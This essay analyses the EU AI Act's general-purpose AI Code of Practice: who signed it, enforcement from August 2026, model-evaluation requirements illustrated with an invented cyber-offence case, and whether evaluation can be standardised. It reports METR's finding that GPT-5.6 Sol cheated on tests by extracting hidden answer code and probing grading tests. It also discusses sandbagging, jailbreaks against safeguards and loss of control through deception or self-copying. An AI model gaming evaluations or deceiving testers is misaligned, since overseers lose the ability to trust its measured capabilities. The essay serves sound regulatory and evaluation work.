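xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security Chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. Under the Commission's rules, opting out of a chapter costs a provider the benefits of the Code only for that chapter's subject. For model evaluation, xAI should therefore be treated like OpenAI. For transparency and copyright it must find its own proof, even though those chapters are the ones that apply to every provider and include a ready-made documentation form.

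Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, cited legal uncertainties and measures that went beyond the scope of the Act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta still has the same duties under the Act, and must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares a company's own measures with those in the Code. A provider that rejects the Code can therefore use other methods, but will probably still have to discuss them in the Code's terms.

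In the FAQ, the Commission also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life. Its stated reason, that it knows less about how they comply, is plausible, but the warning also puts pressure on companies to sign. Article 92 of the Act adds somewhat to this pressure. It allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the information it has requested is insufficient, and a company that follows its own methods has to supply more information before the AI Office understands those methods.

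### How commitments affect fines

Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments in codes of practice into account when it sets the amount of a fine, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat adherence as a possible mitigating factor, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. That seems fair to a company that followed the Code and still fell short of the Act. A signatory that promised certain tests and then skipped them would have a much weaker claim to leniency, and Article 101's wording would even allow the Commission to count the broken promise against it.

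To fine a provider, the Commission must find that it intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, ignored a request for information or for measures, or denied access to a model. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not enough by itself. A signatory that missed a step could still argue that it had met the legal duty in another way. The missed step would be evidence against it, but the Commission would have to connect that step to an infringement.

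Meta has no Code commitments that could reduce a fine, but it could make similar commitments later. Under Article 93(3), a provider in a structured dialogue with the AI Office can offer to take measures against a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Article 101, which covers fines, lists these commitments alongside those made in codes. The maximum fine is the same for all three companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so the Commission would not have the final say on how much signing the Code should reduce it.

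### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The AI Office gained some new support along with its enforcement powers. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and the 60-member scientific panel. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became lead scientific adviser.

The first formal requests for information followed within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One set concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. In the other set, the Commission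 asked more than 30 companies for detailed summaries of their training content and an explanation of how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had neither published such a summary nor taken part in informal compliance dialogues with the AI Office.

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were sent on 24 August, so 29 August may be when they became public. They were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. The rules for models contain no such exception. Article 91 obliges the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not.

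By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report of 11 October, adds that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the requests did not in themselves establish a breach. It mentions no fines. Arab48 says the replies from more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, whereas Mondaq links that number to training summaries and copyright. Mondaq's account is more detailed and fits better with Mätzler's, in which only providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

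These events do not yet show that signing makes a difference. The Commission has not published the names of the recipients, so nobody outside can compare how it treats signatories and non-signatories. The criteria for the second set were a missing summary and a lack of dialogue, not whether a company had signed. Signatories probably had more contact with the AI Office beforehand, which would have kept many of them off that list, but a non-signatory that had talked to the AI Office would have been left off too. At least one signatory probably received the questions about safety in the first set, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed and develop some of the most advanced models. The promised advantage may instead be that signatories get fewer follow-up questions, but outsiders could check this only if the Commission published figures.

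Under the Act, the Commission's next step also depends on the duty in question. Article 93 lets it request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, such as completing documentation, but that clause does not mention Article 55. To require measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern. It can still fine a provider for poor evaluations, or request that it restrict or withdraw the model where this is necessary and appropriate. But the Commission cannot simply order a provider whose testing is merely careless to test again, which makes the Code's commitments more useful to the Commission.

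### Policy choices without a legislature

Critics object that the important choices were made in the wrong place. Parliament and the Council agreed on duties as broad as "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and 13 independent experts then decided in detail what a responsible company should do. Neither institution voted on the result. The AI Office organised the drafting, helped assess the text and now enforces the duties behind it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes how ambiguities in the law left such policy choices to the AI Office. Industry and civil-society groups also argued about policy during the drafting. Industry objected to any obligation beyond the Act, while civil-society groups wanted stronger measures such as mandatory external assessments.

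On corporate governance, for example, Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), provide resources for them and promote a healthy risk culture. Article 55 does not prescribe how a company should organise its risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret statutes, by considering its wording, context and purpose and applying general principles of EU law such as proportionality. The study also offers companies a detailed checklist, which takes the guidance another step away from what the legislators wrote.

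Defenders of the Code reply that it is voluntary. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did, or withdraw later, and signatories can decide whether to sign an updated version. The legislators also chose this method deliberately. In Article 56 they listed the subjects a code should cover, including the types of systemic risk and the procedures for assessing and managing them, and they required attention to the interests of everyone affected. They reopened that article in 2026 and kept the arrangement. Someone has to specify what general duties require, and without a public code the AI Office would probably have done so case by case, in confidential discussions with each company.

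The second part of this reply is stronger than the first. Signing is voluntary, but the Code also affects companies that refuse. They have to explain themselves to an authority that uses it as a reference point, and Mätzler reads the first requests as showing that the AI Office expects providers either to sign or to comply with the three chapters "another way". A company that refuses can still accept that its practice falls short of the Code and argue that the Act does not require more. The Commission could not fine it merely for departing from a text it never signed. The repeal of general validity secured that argument, since the Commission can no longer extend the Code to everyone.

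The repeal also disadvantaged the critics, because approval by implementing act would have required a vote by representatives of the member states. That vote was the only point at which elected governments could have formally accepted or rejected the Code. The member states still have a say through the AI Board's opinion on adequacy, but the Commission can depart from it. The Code now has less legal force than the 2024 Act allowed for, and its content is under less political control.

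## What the Code asks of a model evaluation

Article 55(1) requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols but names none. For signatories, the Code's Safety and Security Chapter supplies most of the detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the duty to evaluate in Commitment 3, on systemic risk analysis, and the quality requirements in Appendix 3.

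Evaluation is one of five parts of this analysis. A signatory also gathers background information that does not depend on the model, such as incident data and expert interviews. It works out how harm could occur, estimates its likelihood and severity, and monitors the model after release. The background information must inform the design of the tests, so a signatory cannot simply run whatever benchmark it already has.

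Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before it places a model on the market and repeat when something important changes. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose, for example after a certain amount of training. These tests do not have to meet the standards of Appendix 3.

### The four specified risks

Every signatory must assess four risks for every model the chapter covers:

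- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to develop or acquire such weapons.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
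- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

These risks call for different kinds of tests. For weapons and cyberattacks, evaluators mainly need to know what the model can do or help someone else do. Loss of control also depends on what the model tends to do without being asked, which the Code calls its propensities. Manipulation depends on how people react, so a test without human participants can measure it only indirectly.

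A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to democratic processes or privacy. It must define measurable risk tiers for the four specified risks, but for other risks it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

### Rigour and the state of the art

Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary breaks down into three properties. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test. Signs of it include a large enough sample, repeated runs under different conditions, and proof that the model did not see the test questions during training. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A signatory can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Reproducibility means others using the same data, code and conditions get consistent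 results.

The glossary offers these signs only as examples. A signatory could therefore leave out a calculation of statistical power, which shows whether a test is large enough to detect an effect, and argue that it had established internal validity another way.

Signatories must also use "at least state-of-the-art" methods. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research beyond best practice. Copying competitors' methods is therefore not enough in principle, although a less advanced method is acceptable if it can conclusively rule out a risk. The signatory chooses the method but must be able to justify its choice if the AI Office asks.

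### Full capability and safeguards

A low score can mean that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. To bring out a capability, which is called elicitation, testers can give the model more computing time, better tools or software that lets it plan and retry, or they can train it further on the task. At a minimum, Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and to test it with the kinds of tools it will have in real products. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms.

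Developers' own reports give some idea of current practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares what eight developers report with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. For example, it records flexible token limits in cyber evaluations, which let a model work longer on a hard problem. Four of the eight developers (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) have not signed the Code, so outsiders already use it to judge non-signatories. The comparison can show which techniques a developer reports, but not whether the developer used them well.

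Appendix 3.3 covers safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. Evaluators must check whether these work as planned, whether people can get around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The tests must include attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). The more the decision to release the model depends on a particular safeguard, the more thoroughly evaluators must test it.

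### Staff, time and outside evaluators

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Appendix 3.4 lists a PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work as indications of this expertise. Teams also need enough computing power, engineering support and information. Where appropriate, they must have access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards, because evaluators learn little about a model's capabilities if it refuses every question.

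The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation time for most risks and methods. Even as an example, the figure is useful to an evaluation team whose managers want to launch sooner.

By default, Appendix 3.5 requires qualified external evaluators to test the model in addition to the signatory's internal testing. They must have adequate access, information and time. They must also be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the signatory and free to reach their own conclusions. A testing firm that earned most of its income from one signatory would probably not meet the independence requirement, even if its contract promised it full freedom.

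Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a signatory can do without external evaluators if it searches for them early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and have no known features that could materially increase the risk. The signatory must also know the reference model well, which usually limits the choice to the signatory's own models or models whose parameters it can inspect.

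This exception saves work on minor updates, but it could let a signatory compare a new model with an old one that nobody had tested to the Code's standard. A reference model normally must have gone through the full assessment, but one that was on the market before the Code's publication can qualify without it, unless there are other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception matters less for a provider's most capable models, which will usually beat their predecessors on the benchmarks.

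After release, the signatory must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### A cyber-offence evaluation, from scenario to report

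Suppose a signatory wants to release Corvus, an invented model that is good at programming. Cyber offence is a specified risk, so the signatory must assess it and write risk scenarios. In one scenario, a criminal group with ordinary hacking skills uses Corvus to break into many hospitals at once and encrypt their records for ransom.

The Code does not specify the number of scenarios, their level of detail or the attacker. It does describe an attacker for model theft, where signatories must consider outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. For misuse, the provider chooses the attacker, and choosing a less skilled one lowers the minimum that the testers must match. The separate requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation limits how far this can weaken the test.

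The provider studies past attacks on hospitals and interviews security experts. It then builds a simulated hospital network in which Corvus has to get from the internet to the backup server and encrypt it. It removes the model's safeguards and gives it standard hacking tools. The table shows five of the provider's next choices.

| Choice | What the Code fixes | What the provider chooses |
|---|---|---|
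| Tasks | Methods that suit the model and the risk, including some open-ended testing | One simulated hospital network, plus ten days of free exploration by security staff |
| Sample size | No number; a large enough sample is one sign of internal validity | 200 attempts |
| Scoring | The provider must report how it scored the test | Share of attempts in which Corvus encrypts the backup server |
| Risk tier | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached | Tier 2 starts at a 20% success rate; tier 3 requires the same success against a well-defended network |
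| Decision rule | An appropriate safety margin and a written justification | Tier 2 safeguards apply if the true success rate could plausibly exceed 10% |

Corvus succeeds in 20 of 200 attempts, or 10%. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 6% to 15%. If the provider had stopped after 20 attempts with two successes, the rate would also have been 10%, but the interval would have been about 1% to 32%. The provider could not then have ruled out that Corvus had already passed the 20% threshold.

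Scoring matters just as much. If a criminal group can attack the same hospital ten times, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 65%. Corvus then looks far more dangerous on the same test results. Which score is more realistic depends on whether a failed attempt alerts the hospital, and the Code leaves that judgement to the provider.

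The upper end of the interval is 15%, so under its own rule the provider must treat Corvus as a tier 2 model and add safeguards. A less cautious signatory could have set the threshold at 40% with a margin of ten percentage points, and released the same model without the added safeguards. Both companies would have measurable tiers, a safety margin and a justification. The AI Office could still reject the second company's justification, but the Code sets no threshold that would settle the dispute.

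Corvus's provider must then turn the test result into an estimate of how likely and severe the harm would be. The Code allows this estimate to be a number or a verbal rating such as "moderate", so a carefully measured success rate can end up expressed as a single word.

The provider adds a filter that blocks requests for help with break-ins. Testers try 60 ways around it, and three work. The provider fixes those three and must then repeat risk identification, analysis and acceptance. Because the release now depends almost entirely on the filter, its tests must be especially thorough. The Code does not specify how many attacks to try or how many successes would be too many.

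Meanwhile, an outside security firm tests the version without safeguards for 20 business days. Using its own tools, it succeeds in 15 of 50 attempts, or 30%. That is three times the provider's figure and suggests that the provider's testers did not bring out the model's full capability. The Code does not require the provider to adopt the higher figure, but the provider must explain whether and how the outside evaluation influenced its decision. The AI Office would probably ask why the two results differ so much.

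All of this goes into a Model Report, which the provider must normally submit to the AI Office by the time Corvus goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith may submit it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report with its reasons for release. The full report contains every result relevant to understanding the risk and explains how the provider elicited and scored the model. It also includes any available reports from the outside evaluators and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification for release would no longer hold.

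For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If 20 of 200 attempted attacks succeed, five random samples have a 59% chance of including none of the successes. The Code partly solves this by also requiring any sample that materially informs the understanding of the risk, and the AI Office can ask for more.

The provider must update the report if, for example, evaluation methods materially improve or a serious incident undermines the report's reasoning. For its most capable models, the provider must normally send an update at least every six months.

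### Is this enough detail?

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 regulatory documents from several jurisdictions and criticises insufficient operational guidance on risk assessment "despite detailed structural requirements". The Corvus example fits that description, since its provider knows what to put in the report but not what success rate would be too high. However, the criticism covers many laws at once, and the paper's summary of the Code has at least one mistake. It describes trigger points as computing thresholds that bring additional legal duties, when signatories choose these points to schedule lighter tests.

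*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these positions as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. The complaint is only partly right for signatories of the Code, who must justify to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable, describe how they decided to proceed, and keep records of key decisions. But the public gets at most a summary, and no measure specifically requires a provider to explain why it stopped testing after, say, 200 attempts.

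The drafters left this flexibility deliberately. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained more precise reporting commitments instead of key performance indicators (measurable targets), and warned stakeholders not to expect such targets in the final version. In the recitals of the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues explain that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". They wanted signatories to improve on existing methods, and to get recognition for alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A fixed list of tests could have discouraged this and might have been out of date within a year.

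This reason is convincing for tasks and tools, which have to change with the models, but less so for statistics. A rule that every success rate must come with a confidence interval would not have become outdated, and would have shown how imprecise a test with only 20 attempts was. Thresholds are harder to set, because they depend on how much risk society should accept as well as on science.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* web page, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs also asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for continuing AI Office guidance on how to comply. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, few enough for the AI Office to examine each company's reasoning individually. But they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and wanted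 the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A less prescriptive code depends more on having enough skilled people to judge providers' justifications.

### How the gaps are being filled

The Signatory Taskforce is the main place where signatories and the AI Office discuss what the measures mean in practice. According to the European Commission, the signatories set it up, and its rules of procedure and list of members are in a document called the Vademecum.

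The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, touched on two of the open choices in the Corvus example. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade-press report in Digital Magazin, says the AI Office explained that signatories can analyse how people use a model as part of their monitoring and feed the results into the risk assessment. Corvus's provider might discover that some users split a break-in into many harmless-looking requests, a tactic its filter tests had missed. The Code had required monitoring after release from the start, although the magazine presents this as a shift from one-off testing to continuous observation.

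The meeting also covered marginal-risk clauses, which let a provider release a riskier model because competitors already offer comparably unsafe ones. The AI Office would accept these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. Corvus's provider could therefore not skip its safeguards just because a rival's model was equally capable of hacking hospitals. This restriction limits the provider's freedom over the decision rule more than anything in Appendix 3 does. However, the AI Office had not yet presented a final method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe. Its explanations do not amend the Code, but a signatory would be unwise to ignore them because the same office supervises it.

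The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about external evaluators' qualifications and independence. Guidance on this is sensible because signatories choose their own evaluators and have an interest in choosing lenient ones.

The European Commission's interpretive study of Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk within a company, helps evaluators less. That commitment was already fairly specific, since it describes an arrangement of committees and managers that counts as fulfilling its main measure, while Appendix 3 has no equivalent description. The study is relevant to evaluation mainly where it discusses the staff, money and computing power that companies must give the people responsible for risk. A similar study of Commitment 3 would be more useful to Corvus's testers.

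Other organisations have produced material that signatories can use, though it has no official status under the Act. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a hypothetical developer might write the risk-management document that the Code requires. METR left some sections as placeholders and warned that the example might not fully adhere to the Code. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is closer to Appendix 3.1, because it collects practices that may improve internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Its suggestions run from design to documentation and cover benchmarks and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

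A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), a network of public AI-testing bodies, covers automated evaluations, including multiple-choice and open-ended tests. It does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests, as Corvus's provider had to do.

The AI Office is also building its own expertise. Mätzler reports that its lead scientific adviser is tasked with supporting model testing and evaluation. The answers to the AI Office's first questions on Article 55 could show it how different signatories choose their samples, thresholds and safety margins. A signatory would then learn from the AI Office's reaction whether its own choices were acceptable, but other companies would benefit only if the AI Office published guidance based on what it learned.

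## Whether model evaluation can be written as a standard

The Code lets each signatory choose its own sample sizes, scoring rules and thresholds, and the AI Office learns about these choices one company at a time. A harmonised standard would have to settle at least some of them in a text that every provider can follow and the Commission can check. Whether experts can write such a text depends largely on what they try to specify.

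### What the Commission's scientists expect

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), calls for standards that address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, because existing international standards tend to protect the goals of the organisation using AI. It also calls for standards that apply across sectors, keep up with the state of the art and fit together.

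The JRC's demand that standards be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" is the hardest of its demands to meet for model evaluation. A document that contains only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity, and a long list of abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive". The JRC wants standards to describe processes and methods precisely enough for someone to verify that a provider followed them.

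*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that standards writers use "shall" to introduce a requirement and "should" to introduce a recommendation. But using "shall" does not make a requirement verifiable. Nobody can verify "Evaluators shall use a sufficient number of attempts", because reasonable people disagree about what is sufficient. If the standard instead said "Evaluators shall report the number of attempts and a 95% confidence interval", an outsider could check compliance in minutes.

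The JRC's paper concerns high-risk systems and gives its authors' views, not official policy. Its call for clarity probably also applies to general-purpose models, because Article 40(2), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the Commission to ask for "clear" and consistent standards for them.

Even the JRC accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Where they cannot, it says, they should ensure that the provider can show its own choices are appropriate.

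### A test, a method or a management process

People who disagree about whether evaluation can be standardised often have different documents in mind. The table shows three things a standard could specify, with an example clause for Corvus, the invented model from the hospital scenario.

| What the standard fixes | Example clause | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A test with a pass mark | Corvus must succeed in fewer than 20% of 200 attacks on a specified simulated hospital network | Run the same test |
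| A method for running and reporting tests | The provider must fix its scoring rule before testing and report every attempt, with a confidence interval | Read the logs and repeat the provider's own test |
| A management process | A named executive must approve the release, and staff must repeat the tests after every major update | Inspect records and interview staff |

A provider would learn the most about whether it may release Corvus from a test with a pass mark, but such a test would also go out of date first. A management process could stay the same for many years, but a company could follow it perfectly and still have a dangerous model. A method would fall between the two, both in how much a provider learns from it and in how long it lasts.

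CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for AI Act purposes, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). They have no comparable document on testing general-purpose models.

The case against standardising evaluation rests on four premises: tests become outdated quickly, existing benchmarks miss the main risks, results depend on conventions, and nobody has agreed how much risk is too much. Each is at least partly true, but they are mainly reasons not to standardise a test with a pass mark.

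### Tests go out of date

As AI models improve, a test can become saturated, meaning it no longer separates the strongest models. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) warns that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, while CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 about 38 months after the Commission's request. If a standard included a test with faulty questions, providers would also have to keep using those questions until the committee revised the standard.

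METR, which tests models on software tasks of different lengths, reached the limits of its test with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so the measurements of such a capable model were unstable.

Even so, a test for dangerous capabilities can stay useful after saturation. If a later version of Corvus succeeds in 95% of its attacks on the simulated hospital, the test can no longer rank it against competing models, but it still shows that the model has passed the 20% threshold. Only the higher risk tiers would need a harder test.

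Leaked questions do more damage, and whether they make a model look more or less dangerous than it is depends on the test. A model that has seen the answers to a hacking exercise during training will look more dangerous, which at least errs on the side of caution. But if the leaked material is the prompts from a safeguard test, the model may refuse only those prompts and look safer than it is. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and a fixed public test is the easiest kind to recognise.

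Hidden questions partly solve this. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. A European standard could refer to such tests without printing the questions, but an organisation would have to keep the questions secret and replace them, which a standard cannot do by itself.

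### Existing benchmarks miss the main risks

Standards writers who wanted to adopt ready-made tests would find few that fit the Code's four specified risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Bench-2-CoP*. They reviewed the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google use in their public reports, and picked five that could bear on the Code's concerns, covering general knowledge, difficult reasoning, common sense, truthfulness and social bias. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

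The researchers then sorted the questions by the 13 capabilities and 9 propensities they took from the Code. Experts and three language models labelled the same sample of 597 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched the experts' most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then used this model to label the full set.

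Hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact, was the most common category, accounting on average for 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions. Unreliable performance accounted for 31.2%. A question could count towards several categories. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

| Risk in the Code | Share of questions with some link to the risk | Questions on the most direct capability |
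|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 1.7% | 17 on such weapons and materials |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | None on evading oversight |

The figure for manipulation overstates how much the questions test for it. The Code does not specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to which risk, so the researchers made these links themselves, and they counted every question on hallucination or bias as a test of manipulation. But a model can get a history question wrong without manipulating anyone. Only 642 questions, 0.3% of the total, test for manipulation directly.

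The study's results cover only some of the tests for these risks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, although programming skill matters for cyberattacks. They also left out SecureBio, a biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic used, and the specialised tests that outside evaluators run, often in confidence. They acknowledge that other safety tests exist and conclude only that public benchmarks are insufficient "on their own". Their results are a good reason not to put popular benchmarks into a standard, but they do not show that testing for these risks is impossible. Prandi and colleagues recommend building new benchmarks for the gaps.

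Even if good specialised tests exist, a drafting committee cannot adopt one that its owner keeps confidential. It could also hardly publish a realistic weapons test in a standard that anyone can read.

### One model, three results

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on a scoring rule. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden grading tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested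 with the same software.

METR then had to decide how to count these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

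The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and answers. If a standard required extra safeguards for models with estimates above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under either of the other rules, but not under the rule that counts cheating as failure.

A standard could require all evaluators to count cheating as failure, as METR normally does. Two laboratories' results for the same model would then no longer differ because of how each scored cheating. Technical standards in other fields often set a single convention when several are defensible and people need to compare results.

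Current American guidance does not set a single rule. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) suggests that evaluators may find and discard cheating attempts where these are rare, and automatically mark them as failures where they are common. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is 71 hours if cheating attempts are discarded and 11.3 hours if they are counted as failures. NIST does not define "rare", so two careful evaluators could follow its advice and publish very different figures. The model's high rate of cheating favours counting the attempts as failures, but a standard would have to specify the rate at which cheating is no longer rare.

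Evaluators can also differ in how they run a test, before any scoring. NIST discovered from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, without internet access, while NIST had been running it with access. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which setting to use. In a test on software vulnerabilities, NIST had forbidden models to look up "any additional information", although it considered downloading and inspecting the target's source code reasonable. It has since rewritten the rule. A method standard could require evaluators to state such rules to the model, enforce them and publish them with the results.

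A common rule would still not make the measurement stable. Even with cheating counted as failure, the confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the hypothetical 24-hour threshold. The interval is wide partly because METR has too few long tasks, a shortage that had already affected its result for Mythos Preview. Discarding the cheating attempts worsens the shortage, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust.

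A single rule could also hide useful information. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when evaluators want to know whether a company can trust the model with a long programming job. But a model that finds and exploits a hidden weakness in its test environment has demonstrated a skill relevant to cyber offence, and for loss of control, the cheating may be the most important result. A good method standard would therefore set one rule for the main figure and require evaluators to also publish the alternative figures and the number of cheating attempts. METR published all three figures, although no law required it to.

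METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A standard could have made the time horizon more comparable, but experts would still have had to decide how much weight to give it.

### Nobody has agreed how much risk is too much

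METR compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. A standard with a pass mark would need a threshold that applies to every provider, but no public authority in the EU has set one.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot contain performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation may be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards that define methods and evidence, and separate profiles that add thresholds for medicine, transport or banking. This works less well for a general-purpose model, whose provider does not know every use in advance. Profiles for each systemic risk, such as cyber offence or biological weapons, would fit better. But medicine and transport have regulators and long experience of acceptable error, whereas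 nobody has comparable experience with AI-enabled cyberattacks.

A threshold is still possible. Lawmakers set speed limits without scientific agreement on how many road deaths are acceptable, and they could set a risk limit for models in the same way. Deciding who should set it is harder. JTC 21's members are technical experts, many of them from companies, and a vote among them would give little legitimacy to a decision about how much danger the public must accept. Until someone with a better mandate decides, a standard could require each provider to set and explain its threshold before testing, which would at least prevent the provider from moving it after seeing the results.

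### A method can outlast its tests

Supporters of standardisation can accept most of the sceptical case and still want a standard. Their standard would set rules for choosing, running and reporting tests but leave out the test questions and thresholds. The need to report uncertainty remains after particular test questions go out of date.

Bisconti and Galisai co-wrote *Bench-2-CoP*, which documents the failings of current benchmarks. They also describe many of the difficulties above, but still argue for standards along these lines.

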